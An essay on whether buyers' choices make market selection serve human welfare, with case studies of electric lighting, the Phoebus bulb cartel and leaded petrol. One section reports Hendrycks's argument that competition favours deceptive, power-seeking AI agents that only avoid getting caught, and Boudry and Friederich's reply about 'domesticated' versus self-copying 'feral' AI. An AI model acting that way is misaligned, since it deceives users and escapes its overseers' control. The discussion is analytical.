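# Whether consumer choice makes market selection track human welfare

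## The argument: nature selects for reproduction, buyers select for themselves

Market selection is the process by which products and firms spread if they earn more than they cost and disappear if they don't. Economists have long compared it with natural selection, which operates regardless of how well an animal's life goes. If competition between firms works the same way, a product could spread through an economy without improving human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. Defenders of unsteered markets reply that buyers decide what survives, and that buyers choose what is good for them.

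People use this reply in disputes about all kinds of regulation, and lately in disputes about artificial intelligence, where a small number of firms compete hard. The argument is serious and has a long history in economics. Its premises could hold in one market and fail in another, so it helps to lay out the steps before asking where it works.

### Survival by reproduction and survival by profit

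Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Under these conditions, whatever leaves more descendants becomes more common. Suppose the carriers of one variant of a gene leave 11 surviving offspring where other animals leave 10. After 50 generations, the variant is about 117 times as common relative to its rival as it was at first. This happens whether or not the carriers enjoy their lives. If the variant also gives them a painful disease after their breeding years, the disease spreads with it. Male lions that take over a pride often kill their predecessors' cubs, which brings the mothers back into breeding condition sooner. The habit does not benefit the lionesses, but it persists because the killers father more cubs.

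The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, applied this reasoning to firms. Textbooks of his day assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that under real uncertainty nobody knows which action will do that, because each action has a spread of possible outcomes and the spreads overlap. But he argued that economists could do without the assumption, because firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the profits come from calculation, habit or luck. A firm's profit has to be positive but need not be the largest possible, and for that the firm need only do better than its actual competitors, much as the fastest runner wins a race in which everybody loafs.

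Alchian illustrated the point with travellers who set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight they never had. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would get through, even though everyone had chosen the same roads as before. Alchian then allowed for the fact that real firms think. They copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and sometimes they copy badly and hit on something new. He treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

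Survival in such a system is weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise owe its survival to skill or to luck.

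Economists took up the idea mainly to defend their assumptions about how firms behave, and they were still studying it half a century later. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, opens with Alchian's statement of the survival test. By itself, the test has no bearing on welfare. In the travellers' case, who keeps going depends on where the petrol is. Customers' money plays the role of petrol in a market, so the effect of selection on welfare depends on what leads customers to spend it.

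### Buyers as the selectors

Defenders of markets call their answer consumer sovereignty. William Hutt, an English economist who taught in Cape Town, brought the phrase into economics in the 1930s to describe the power people exercise whenever they buy something or decline to. Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist, gave the idea its most sweeping form in *Human Action* (1949). He wrote that consumers are the captain of production and that entrepreneurs, who seem to be in charge, only steer. An owner who ignores what customers want loses his capital to someone who listens to them. Mises compared the market to an election in which every penny is a ballot. He thought it worked better than a political election because a minority of buyers gets the goods it wants as long as there are enough of them to cover the cost, while a political minority gets nothing for its votes.

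Both men made a claim about whose wishes prevail. To conclude that people's lives go better as a result, one must also assume that their wishes are a decent guide to their welfare, and critics challenged this assumption. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if firms use advertising to create the wants they then satisfy, satisfying those wants is poor evidence that they have served anyone. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that almost all wants beyond the bodily ones come from other people. People learn to want novels, for example, and that doesn't make novels less valuable. Nor can one producer dictate what people come to want, since its rivals are trying to influence the same public. I think most economists would agree with Hayek that the origin of a want does not discredit it, but some wants are still bad for the people who have them, wherever they came from.

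The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) makes the case much more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. When a willing buyer meets a willing seller, he writes, "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen". A seller who fails to attract buyers must learn and change or leave the market, which he calls market discipline. He accepts the evolutionary comparison but uses it in the market's favor, writing that the combination of technology and markets "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas". In his account, ideas compete, the most productive ones win, and people receive the results as goods and services they would not otherwise have had. He adds that most of the gain goes to users, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create.

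Andreessen says expressly that markets do not need people to be wise or kind, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. An attraction of this argument is that it does not require sellers to be virtuous. For the exchange to benefit both sides, though, buyers as well as sellers must be able to tell a benefit from a loss.

### Two coffees and a pesticide

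As an example of this mechanism, suppose two firms, Arbor and Beck, sell coffee to 1,000 people, who each buy one bag a month. Both firms charge £8 a bag, and each has overheads of £300 a month. A bag costs Arbor £6 to produce and Beck £7. A typical buyer's willingness to pay, the most she would give for a bag, is £14 for Arbor's coffee and £11 for Beck's. Her gain is her willingness to pay minus the price, so she gains £6 if she buys from Arbor and £3 if she buys from Beck. The consumer surplus is the sum of all buyers' gains. Each firm starts with 500 customers, and every year one in five customers compares the two coffees and chooses the one that gives her the larger gain.

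After three years Beck is down to 256 customers. The £1 it earns on each bag no longer covers its overheads, so it loses £44 a month. By Alchian's test it must now change or close. Meanwhile, consumer surplus has risen from £4,500 a month to £5,232 because buyers have switched to Arbor's better product, and it will reach £6,000 if the rest follow.

Now suppose that Arbor's beans are cheap and plentiful because of a pesticide, and that its residue makes coffee drinkers ill many years later. Suppose too that a buyer who knew this would pay £5 a bag to avoid the residue, but that buyers don't know. Prices, production costs and apparent gains are the same as before, so customers leave Beck at the same rate and Beck starts losing money in the same year. But a bag from Arbor is really worth £9 to the person who drinks it. She gains £1 from it, and would have gained £3 from a bag from Beck, so every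 customer who switches makes herself £2 a month worse off.

| | Arbor's customers | Beck's customers | Beck's monthly profit | Monthly consumer surplus, no pesticide | Monthly consumer surplus, hidden harm of £5 a bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | £200 | £4,500 | £2,000 |
| After 1 year | 600 | 400 | £100 | £4,800 | £1,800 |
| After 2 years | 680 | 320 | £20 | £5,040 | £1,640 |
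| After 3 years | 744 | 256 | −£44 | £5,232 | £1,512 |

The outcome is still bad if we include the firms' profits. After deducting the harm, a bag from Arbor is worth £3 more than it costs to produce, compared with £4 for a bag from Beck. The good case and the bad one look the same in both firms' accounts. Beck's obvious way to survive is to start using the pesticide.

The pesticide example comes from Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, whose 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" has become a standard reference for people who think competition destroys what humans value. Alexander used Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in the Bible, as a name for situations in which everyone has to give up something they value because anyone who keeps it loses to those who don't. One of his cases is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*,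 a long reply to the essay, works through the numbers. Waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so their combined waste reduces everyone's profits to zero. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each makes $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off makes $999 while the others make $699, so the others switch theirs off too and profits return to zero.

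Alexander asked why traps like this have not already taken over the whole world, and one of his four answers was the argument about buyers. *Moloch Hasn't Won*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises it as the claim that people often compete to maximise things we care about, so we at least get those things. A coffee grower competing desperately with other growers still has to produce coffee that people like. Alexander did not expect this protection to last, and he used the pesticide to explain why. Once growers find it, there is "a tiny uncoupling" between selling to customers and satisfying their values, and growers sacrifice those values. As technology improves, sellers get better at finding such gaps. In the long run he trusted only coordination, meaning deliberate agreement to stop, whether through government or otherwise.

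Mowshowitz thinks that this badly overstates how common the traps are. He observes that the disasters on Alexander's list mostly have not happened. Poisons do not keep turning up in coffee, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most communities get most people to pitch in. In his view, people who despair are picturing something close to perfect competition, where countless sellers offer identical goods, everyone knows everything and price falls to the cost of production. A firm in such a market fails if it spends any money on anything but survival. Real markets have slack, and people use it to hold on to what they value. But he does not think this will save anyone from an artificial general intelligence or another optimiser of comparable strength.

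This seems a fair correction to the essay's gloom, but it is much weaker as support for the argument about buyers. Mowshowitz lists observations without data and ends by asking what keeps the disasters away, a question he leaves for later. Coffee might be clean because drinkers are discerning. But it might equally be clean because of food inspectors, courts or conscientious growers, in which case something other than buyers' choices makes it safe.

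Nintil makes a different objection, that capitalism was never much like evolution. Evolution works by mindless trial and error, so it can't prepare for a future event such as a meteorite strike. People can anticipate events, and they learn from one another across the whole economy at once. This is all true, and Alchian's pure-chance model leaves it out by design. But sellers use their foresight to find profit. It helps them reach good products sooner than blind firms would when profit and welfare go together, but it also helps them reach products like the pesticide sooner when they don't.

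### Domesticated machines

A recent dispute about artificial intelligence explicitly raises the question of who does the selecting. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and that the winners will probably have undesirable traits. He started from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants propagate. AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, developers build new versions out of old ones, and firms adopt some far more widely than others. A company that instructs its AI agent never to break the law leaves it fewer options than a rival whose agent only has to avoid getting caught, so the rival's agent will tend to do better. Under this competitive pressure, companies and governments that insist on scruples fall behind. Hendrycks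 expected the successful agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that the conclusion follows. They point out that the conditions are minimal and that dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, the opposite of what Hendrycks fears, because they did not breed dogs that bit people. Darwin used breeding to introduce natural selection, and wrote that "Man selects only for his own good". On this account, predicting which traits will emerge depends on whether selection is blind or guided by agents who can see what they are choosing.

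Biologists usually consider an animal population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems met this criterion when Boudry and Friederich were writing. People decided what to build and release; GPT-4, in their example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself. They argue that markets need not undermine this control, because consumer preferences are the main selection pressure on products. Their strongest example is aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer, because passengers care about safety and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and led to costly settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. In their account, nuclear power followed a similar path, despite early predictions that competition would weaken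 its safety standards.

These histories show that fierce competition and rising safety can go together, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from buyers, because both industries also have strict regulators and heavy legal liability. Boudry and Friederich likewise say that competition does not erode safety provided that things like consumer preferences, regulation and liability law determine the selection pressures. Air travel is also a favorable case for buyers. A crash makes the news everywhere and investigators establish what went wrong, so passengers learn about the defect in a way that Arbor's customers never do.

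The comparison with dogs also depends on who the breeder is. Selection gives products the traits that their selectors want, and selectors can want bad things. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, and add that an AI system built by an army to be as lethal as possible would count as domesticated in their sense. They warn that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". A commercial AI developer wants revenue, so it will select for the user's benefit to the extent that users can recognise that benefit and pay for it. Hendrycks listed being useful to the user and only appearing useful as separate traits that might help an AI system to spread. Boudry and Friederich allow for the same possibility when they write that companies lose ground to rivals that are better at satisfying consumer demand "or just manipulating consumers into buying".

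The two sides are closer than they first appear. The philosophers dispute the claim that market competition will breed an instinct for dominance into machines, and the dog-breeding analogy is a good reply to that claim. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, and they call such systems feral. Short of that, the question between them is whether the people choosing AI systems will keep to their own criteria under competitive pressure or, like a breeder who needs to sell puppies to stay in business, select for what sells.

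### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economists have a precise result in this area. The first welfare theorem, for which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu supplied the modern proofs in 1951, establishes that a competitive market outcome is Pareto efficient if certain assumptions hold. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The assumptions are demanding:

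- Everything that anyone cares about has a market and a price, so that no cost or benefit of a trade falls on people outside it.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- Everyone knows what they are buying.
- People would always prefer a little more of something to what they have.

The proof starts with a settled market and a proposed rearrangement that Ann would prefer and nobody else would mind. At market prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they have to spend. If one cost less, its owner could have afforded that bundle plus a little extra, and would have preferred this to what she bought. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the whole population has to spend, which is the value of everything the economy started with plus the profits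 of its firms. But firms are already producing whatever is most profitable at these prices, so no possible production plan could yield bundles worth that much, and the rearrangement is impossible.

"She would have bought it already" assumes that the thing is on sale and that Ann knows what it is. "Nobody else would mind" assumes that people are affected only by their own bundles, so it fails if Ann's purchase sends smoke into her neighbour's garden. "Better off" means "has something she ranks higher" throughout, and the theorem takes Ann's ranking as given. If Arbor's customers don't know about the pesticide, the assumption about knowledge fails and the theorem does not apply. If they know about it and drink the coffee anyway, because an illness in twenty years' time does not feel real to them, the theorem still applies, and by its standard they have done the best they could.

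Very different outcomes can be efficient in this sense. If two people divide 100 loaves, every division that wastes nothing is Pareto efficient, including the one that gives one person all the loaves and lets the other starve. The theorem gives no way to rank these divisions, because moving from one to another always takes bread from somebody. It also describes a market that has already settled, and doesn't show that selection among actual firms will reach that state. Alchian compared this difficulty to that of a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but may never reach the top of the mound, since that might mean going down first.

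### The four conditions

The argument is that sellers need profit to survive, and they get it from buyers, who pay for what they prefer and leave the rest. The market therefore selects for what makes people's lives better, provided that four conditions hold. Buyers must judge well what is good for them, their purchases must harm no one else, they must be able to leave a seller, and they must be the people whose welfare is at issue, with spending spread among them. A market that fails one of these conditions may still serve human welfare, but because of law or luck rather than consumer choice.

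Buyers can judge well and still make mistakes. If Arbor's customers made scattered mistakes, some overrating its coffee and others underrating it, the better coffee would still gain ground, but more slowly. Repeat purchases also help, since anyone can tell after one bag that a coffee tastes burnt. The damage comes from errors that buyers make in the same direction and that experience does not correct, such as failing to notice that the residue is slowly making them ill. The damage is worse when sellers contribute to these errors. Manipulation is influence that raises sales by exploiting a buyer's errors or weaknesses instead of serving her interests, and a firm that is good at it passes Alchian's test as easily as a firm that makes good coffee.

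Even faultless judgement by buyers does not by itself protect people outside the trade. Suppose the residue harms villagers downstream of Arbor's plantation but not coffee drinkers. Drinkers who cared only about their own coffee would still switch to Arbor, even after reading a full report on the residue. The harm to the villagers is an externality, an effect of a trade on someone who is neither its buyer nor its seller. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that a firm and the people it harms could in principle bargain over the harm if bargaining cost nothing, but it usually costs too much when there are many victims. Andreessen denies any inherent conflict between technological capitalism and the environment, and notes that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a century ago. Buyers' choices and pollution laws might both contribute to such a fall, and we can't separate their effects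 from this comparison alone.

Buyers who judge well and harm nobody still have to be able to act on their judgement. In the coffee market, one customer in five compared the two firms each year. If none of them had been able to switch, Beck would have kept its 500 customers and its profit indefinitely while selling the worse product. A seller has market power if it can raise prices or lower quality without losing most of its customers, and the more market power a firm has, the less can be inferred from its survival about what buyers think of it. The economist Sidney Winter made a related criticism of Alchian, that selection is weak when competition is weak. Andreessen recognises the danger and gives monopolists the motto "We don't care, because we don't have to", but he also asserts that markets prevent monopolies, in which case buyers would always be able to switch. Nintil is less worried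 about firms that merge or form cartels, treating them as proof that capitalists can cooperate to avoid ruinous competition, and argues that if a cartel did harm, newcomers would see a chance of profit and enter. That may be true where entry is easy, but where it is hard, firms that stop competing with each other can also serve their customers badly without losing them.

Everything so far has measured value by willingness to pay, which depends on both how much someone wants a thing and how much money she has. A person with £4 left cannot buy a £14 bag of coffee, however badly she wants it, so her wish won't influence what sellers offer. Mises admitted that the rich cast more votes in his market election, but answered that consumers had made them rich by rewarding them for good service. That holds for fortunes that came from serving customers, and much less well for those that came from inheritance,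 conquest or a monopoly. As spending becomes more concentrated, market selection more closely follows the wishes of a few.

The argument also assumes that buyers are people. Andreessen writes that falling prices benefit everyone who buys goods and services, "which is to say everyone", and for most of economic history nobody had reason to question the phrase. But the proof of the first welfare theorem doesn't require a buyer to be human. It requires only a budget and a consistent ranking of bundles, which a piece of software with a bank account could have. In a market without human buyers, sellers would still face Alchian's test of making a profit, and the outcome could still be Pareto efficient, but with respect to the software's rankings instead of human preferences.

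## Electric light: a market where buyers' choices served them

Andreessen counts lighting among the triumphs of technology: "We had a problem of darkness, so we invented electric lighting." The example suits his case because nearly everybody wants light after sunset and sellers have replaced the product several times. An economist has worked out how those replacements affected the people who bought them.

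### Pricing light instead of lamps

In the mid-1990s William Nordhaus of Yale burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the glow with a light meter. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcup of oil burned all day, as BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts. Nordhaus was investigating an error in inflation statistics. A statistician who tracks the price of candles, and later the price of bulbs, has no record of what happened when people switched from one to the other. Nordhaus therefore calculated the price of light itself, which is what people wanted from both.

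He measured light in lumen-hours. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so burning one for an hour yields 13 lumen-hours. For each technology, he divided the cost of a given quantity of light by the hourly wage to get the hours of work needed to pay for it. By this measure, 1,000 lumen-hours took a prehistoric wood-gatherer about 58 hours of labour, according to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, and still took about five hours in 1800.

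The table instead shows how much light 60 hours' work would buy, measured by how long one modern bulb of about 1,100 lumens would take to produce it. The candle and kerosene rows are converted from figures by the science writer Matt Ridley, quoted in Big Think. The other rows follow the BBC's account of Nordhaus.

| Source of light | Light from 60 hours' work, in modern-bulb time |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
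| Tallow candles, 1800 | 10 hours |
| Kerosene lamp, 1880 | 10 days |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Incandescent bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

Between 1800 and the early 1990s the labour cost of light fell by a factor of about 45,000. Part of that fall came from rising wages rather than better lamps, since an hour's pay came to buy more of almost everything. But the inflation-adjusted price of light also fell more than a thousandfold. Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus* reports that the 1992 price was less than a tenth of one percent of the 1800 price.

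Nordhaus's series ends before light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were common in homes. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* presents a later British series that runs to 2023 and gives the price of light in year-2000 pounds instead of hours of work. A million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023.

The two middle rows of the table show that light from an early electric bulb in 1900 took about as much work to buy as light from a kerosene lamp twenty years before. People who chose the bulb must have wanted its other advantages. An electric bulb doesn't drip, smell or start a fire when someone knocks it over. A price per lumen-hour leaves out these advantages, so Nordhaus's figures probably understate what buyers gained.

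### Why the conditions nearly held

Buyers are unlikely to stay wrong about a product they use every night and replace often. Anyone who lit a tallow candle knew by the end of the evening how dim it was, how badly it smelled and how soon it ran out. In May 1743 Edward Holyoake, the president of Harvard, recorded that his household had spent two days making 78 pounds of candles, and six months later he wrote that they were all gone.

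Buyers responded strongly to the price of light. In *The long run demand for lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimated how British demand changed with income and price over three centuries. Between the 1840s and the 1890s the response to price strengthened to −1.7, meaning a 1% fall in price went with a 1.7% rise in use, so total spending on light rose as it got cheaper. British consumption of light grew 295,000-fold from 1700 to 2010, according to Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*.

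Rising consumption alone does not prove that anyone was better off, since cigarette sales rose too. But the falling price of light lets us estimate a minimum gain. A worker who spent 60 hours' pay on candles around 1800 could burn one for two hours and twenty minutes every evening of the year. By 1900 the same amount of light took between two and three hours' pay. Even if her descendants wanted no more light than she did, they would have had more than 57 hours' pay left for other things. Any benefit from using more light would add to that gain.

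Buyers' switching also accounts for much of the technical progress. The candles on sale in 1900 gave less than three times as much light per unit of energy as those of 1700. Average British lighting, which Our World in Data weights by how much of each source people used, became more than 800 times as efficient between 1700 and 2000. People had to abandon candles for gas, and gas for electricity, because better candle-making could not have produced that gain. Fouquet (2026), in *A historical perspective on energy innovation*, likewise finds that people's pursuit of cheaper and better services often drove such transitions.

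Buyers still lacked some of the information they needed to choose well. In the 1860s and 1870s, some American dealers diluted their kerosene with naphtha, a cheaper and more volatile liquid that made lamps explode, and customers could not tell good oil from bad by looking. States responded by requiring inspectors to test the temperature at which the oil caught fire, and John D. Rockefeller named his company Standard Oil partly to promise consistent quality.

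The other conditions also held imperfectly. A reading lamp mostly affects the person reading, but whalers killed sperm whales for candles and lamp oil, and gasworks and coal-fired power stations fouled the air for everyone nearby. Nordhaus likes to say that kerosene saved the whales. If it did, that was an unintended effect of its price, and it was temporary, because twentieth-century whalers with factory ships killed more sperm whales than the lamp-oil trade ever had. A dissatisfied household could switch brands of bulb at its next purchase because sockets were standard, but it usually could not switch electricity companies, which is why regulators or city councils controlled the rates.

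Almost everyone wanted light, so the market was never only for the rich, though the poor waited longest. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, because companies did not expect to earn back the cost of running wires to scattered farmhouses. Most of the rest got it after the federal government began lending money for rural lines.

### Who keeps the gains from an invention

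Andreessen's claim that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create comes from separate work by Nordhaus, a 2004 paper that NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises. The paper examines the extra profit, above an ordinary return on capital, that a firm earns by innovating, which Nordhaus called Schumpeterian profit after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. If a firm finds a way to make something more cheaply, the saving goes either to the firm as profit or to its customers as a lower price. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits across American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept less of the saving when prices fell more closely in line with costs.

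Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the saving at first, and judged that their share then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals catch up. If a new process saves £100 a year for ever, the inventor gets £7 in the first year, £5.60 in the second and £4.48 in the third. At a discount rate of 9% a year, chosen here for illustration, the whole saving is worth about £1,200 today and the inventor's part about £26, or 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's result. Most of the other 98% reaches buyers long after rivals have caught up.

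Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture a tiny fraction of the social return. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would likewise be rich only until his neighbours learned it too and gold became as cheap as lead. Nordhaus's result is an average over half a century, so the maker of a patented drug or a firm with no close rivals may keep far more. He also assumed that measured productivity growth came from innovation, and his data end in 2001, before the largest internet companies earned most of their profits. But official prices miss much of the benefit of new products, as his own work on light had shown, so the buyers' share may be even larger than he found.

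Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". But Nordhaus measured how innovators and buyers divide a gain, and he took the size of the gain from market data. Suppose the pesticide in the earlier example saves the coffee firm Arbor £1 a bag, and competition forces it to pass 98p of this on to customers. By Nordhaus's method, the drinkers receive 98% of the gain, but each is £4.02 worse off per bag because the hidden illness costs them £5. The method would also give 98% if the residue poisoned villagers downstream instead.

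The word "inherently" is also wrong. Innovators keep little of the gains because rivals copy them and drive the price down, but firms can sometimes agree not to compete.

### The Phoebus cartel

The world's main lampmakers agreed to exactly that in Geneva on 23 December 1924, a date that The Paris Review's *Planned Obsolescence* (2014) takes from the media historian Markus Krajewski. They included Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, and General Electric took part through its overseas companies. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) gives the agreement's title as the Convention for the Development and Progress of the International Incandescent Electric Lamp. The members divided up national markets and set sales quotas through a Swiss company, Phoebus. They also agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours.

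According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Story Behind the Story Behind the Great Lightbulb Conspiracy*, Krajewski reconstructed the scheme from Osram's company records in the Berlin municipal archives. Member factories sent sample bulbs to a central laboratory and paid fines if the bulbs lasted too long. Sources differ on how much bulb life buyers lost. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Light Bulb Cartel*, following Krajewski, puts the life of a bulb in 1924 at 2,500 hours or more. Krajewski's figures for the members' actual output show a smaller drop, from an average of 1,800 hours in 1926 to about 1,200 in 1933–34.

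The lampmakers had a respectable defence. A hotter filament turns more of its electricity into light, but its tungsten also evaporates faster. As a rule of thumb, running a bulb at 5% above its rated voltage gives about 18% more light for 8% more power, and halves its life. Around 1930, Americans paid roughly 6 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity and 20 cents for a bulb. At those prices, a 60-watt bulb uses $3.60 of electricity in 1,000 hours. A cooler bulb that lasted twice as long would save its owner half the price of a bulb, or 10 cents, over that time. But it would need about 9% more electricity to give the same light, which would cost her 32 cents, so she is better off with the shorter-lived bulb. In 1951 Britain's Monopolies Commission dismissed the charge against Phoebus, accepting the evidence of engineers and the electricity authority that 1,000 hours was the best available compromise.

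The members had to fine each other to get short-lived bulbs made, which is odd if those bulbs were a bargain for buyers. One innocent explanation is that customers notice how often they change a bulb, but their electricity bills don't show how much went on light, so a maker could have won them over with a durable bulb that wasted their money. The correspondence that Krajewski found, however, shows that the members were thinking about sales. Both explanations could be true, and the 1,000-hour rule may have done buyers little harm whatever the members intended. Quotas and reserved territories are much harder to excuse, because they kept out the rivals that customers might have switched to.

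Some rivals entered the market anyway. Small Japanese workshops exported cheap bulbs, and in 1931 a Scandinavian venture led by Sweden's consumer cooperatives began selling lamps well below the cartel's price. Nintil expects high prices to attract this kind of entry. The competition weakened Phoebus but did not end it. The members had meant their agreement to run until 1955, but the Second World War broke it up in 1939. The cartel lasted nearly fifteen years in an industry where buyers could otherwise judge products and switch quite well, which counts against Andreessen's claim that markets prevent cartels. Even so, light was far cheaper after the cartel than before it.

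### Buyers, laboratories and standards

Minimum efficiency standards can explain only the last part of this history. Governments mostly left ordinary household bulbs unregulated until the 2000s, after nearly all of the fall that Nordhaus measured had taken place. The United States passed a law in 2007 that raised the minimum in stages, and the European Union began phasing out the old incandescent bulbs in 2009.

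Public research is harder to set aside. White LED lighting needs blue light, which engineers could not produce efficiently for decades after the first red LEDs of the 1960s. Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano solved much of the problem at Nagoya University, and Shuji Nakamura did so at Nichia, a private company. The three shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physics. Nordhaus's 2% gives a reason to expect this mixture of public and private research. A firm that will keep so little of its discovery's value has a weak incentive to pay for years of uncertain research, and buyers can only choose among lamps that somebody has already invented.

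Once LED bulbs were good and cheap, buyers took them up quickly. In surveys by the US Energy Information Administration, 4% of households used LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting in 2015, and 47% did in 2020. Shops still sold halogen bulbs then, an improved incandescent type that met the 2007 law, so households weren't forced to switch, although rebates from electricity companies encouraged them to. Households had been much less keen on compact fluorescents, which also saved electricity but were slow to brighten and often gave an unpleasant light. A regulator looking only at energy use might have pushed people into buying compact fluorescents, even though they were worse than LEDs.

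The economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky tested whether buyers needed a push towards efficient bulbs. In two randomised experiments, published in 2015, they told some shoppers what each kind of bulb would cost to run. They concluded that ignorance and inattention could justify a moderate subsidy for efficient bulbs but could not by themselves justify banning incandescents, because many informed shoppers still preferred them. This moderately supports the claim that buyers judge well. A standard could still be justified on other grounds, because the smoke and carbon dioxide from generating the electricity affect people who had no say in which bulb the shopper chose.

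## Leaded petrol: when the harm falls on people who are not buying

Leaded petrol was on sale somewhere in the world from 1923 to 2021. Drivers liked it because it gave them more power for less money. But the lead came out in the exhaust, and the people who breathed it included millions of children who had never bought petrol. Power stations had also sent smoke over people who weren't buying the electricity. With leaded petrol, the harm to people who weren't buying it was many times greater than the money the lead saved.

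### How lead got into petrol

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air and then lights it with a spark. Squeezing harder gets more work out of each litre of fuel, but too much pressure makes some of the mixture explode early. This early explosion, called knock, wastes power and can damage the engine. In 1921, according to Chemistry World, chemists at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead improved engine performance; less than a teaspoon per gallon stopped the knock.

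Alcohol also worked. According to Kovarik, in *Ethyl*, fuel makers had blended it into petrol for this purpose before anyone tried lead, and Charles Kettering, who ran General Motors' research, was among the experts who thought it was the fuel of the future. But petrol needed far more alcohol than lead for the same effect, and General Motors could patent the use of lead, while anyone could use alcohol. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the lead additive.

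That October, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died. Men had already died at other plants. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. When a newspaper asked the chemist Thomas Midgley, who had led the Dayton work, whether the fuel would poison the public, he joked about the danger and falsely claimed that nothing else would work, as Scroll.in describes. Yandell Henderson, a gas warfare expert at Yale, estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on Fifth Avenue.

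The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records that Kettering gave the history of the additive near the start. The companies argued that the deaths were a factory problem that better equipment would solve, and that the diluted fuel was safe. One Ethyl executive called the additive an apparent gift of God. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, feared that the public would be slowly poisoned.

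Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that wider use over a longer time might prove more dangerous, and urged the government to keep studying leaded petrol. The government didn't, and for about forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. He held that the body copes with lead below a certain level and that critics had to prove otherwise.

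### Why a cleaner refiner lost customers

Suppose a refiner in 1930 left lead out of its petrol. The petrol would knock in newer engines, and drivers would notice on steep hills. The refiner could prevent the knock with extra refining or alcohol, but it would then have to charge more or earn less. In a city with 100,000 cars, a driver who paid the higher price would remove only about one part in 100,000 of the traffic lead her own children breathed, so even a well-informed and devoted parent would gain almost nothing by switching alone. Customers would therefore switch to leaded brands, and the refiner would have to add lead or lose business. Carmakers would also design engines for leaded petrol, which would make unleaded even harder to sell.

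The trap resembles the one in Alexander's lake of fish farms, except that many of the people harmed by leaded petrol did not buy it. An agreement among drivers to stop using it would have protected the children, who could not have proposed one themselves.

Some unleaded petrol remained on the market. The American Oil Company sold a lead-free premium brand in the eastern United States for decades, and advertised it as better for engines, a benefit that went to the buyers themselves.

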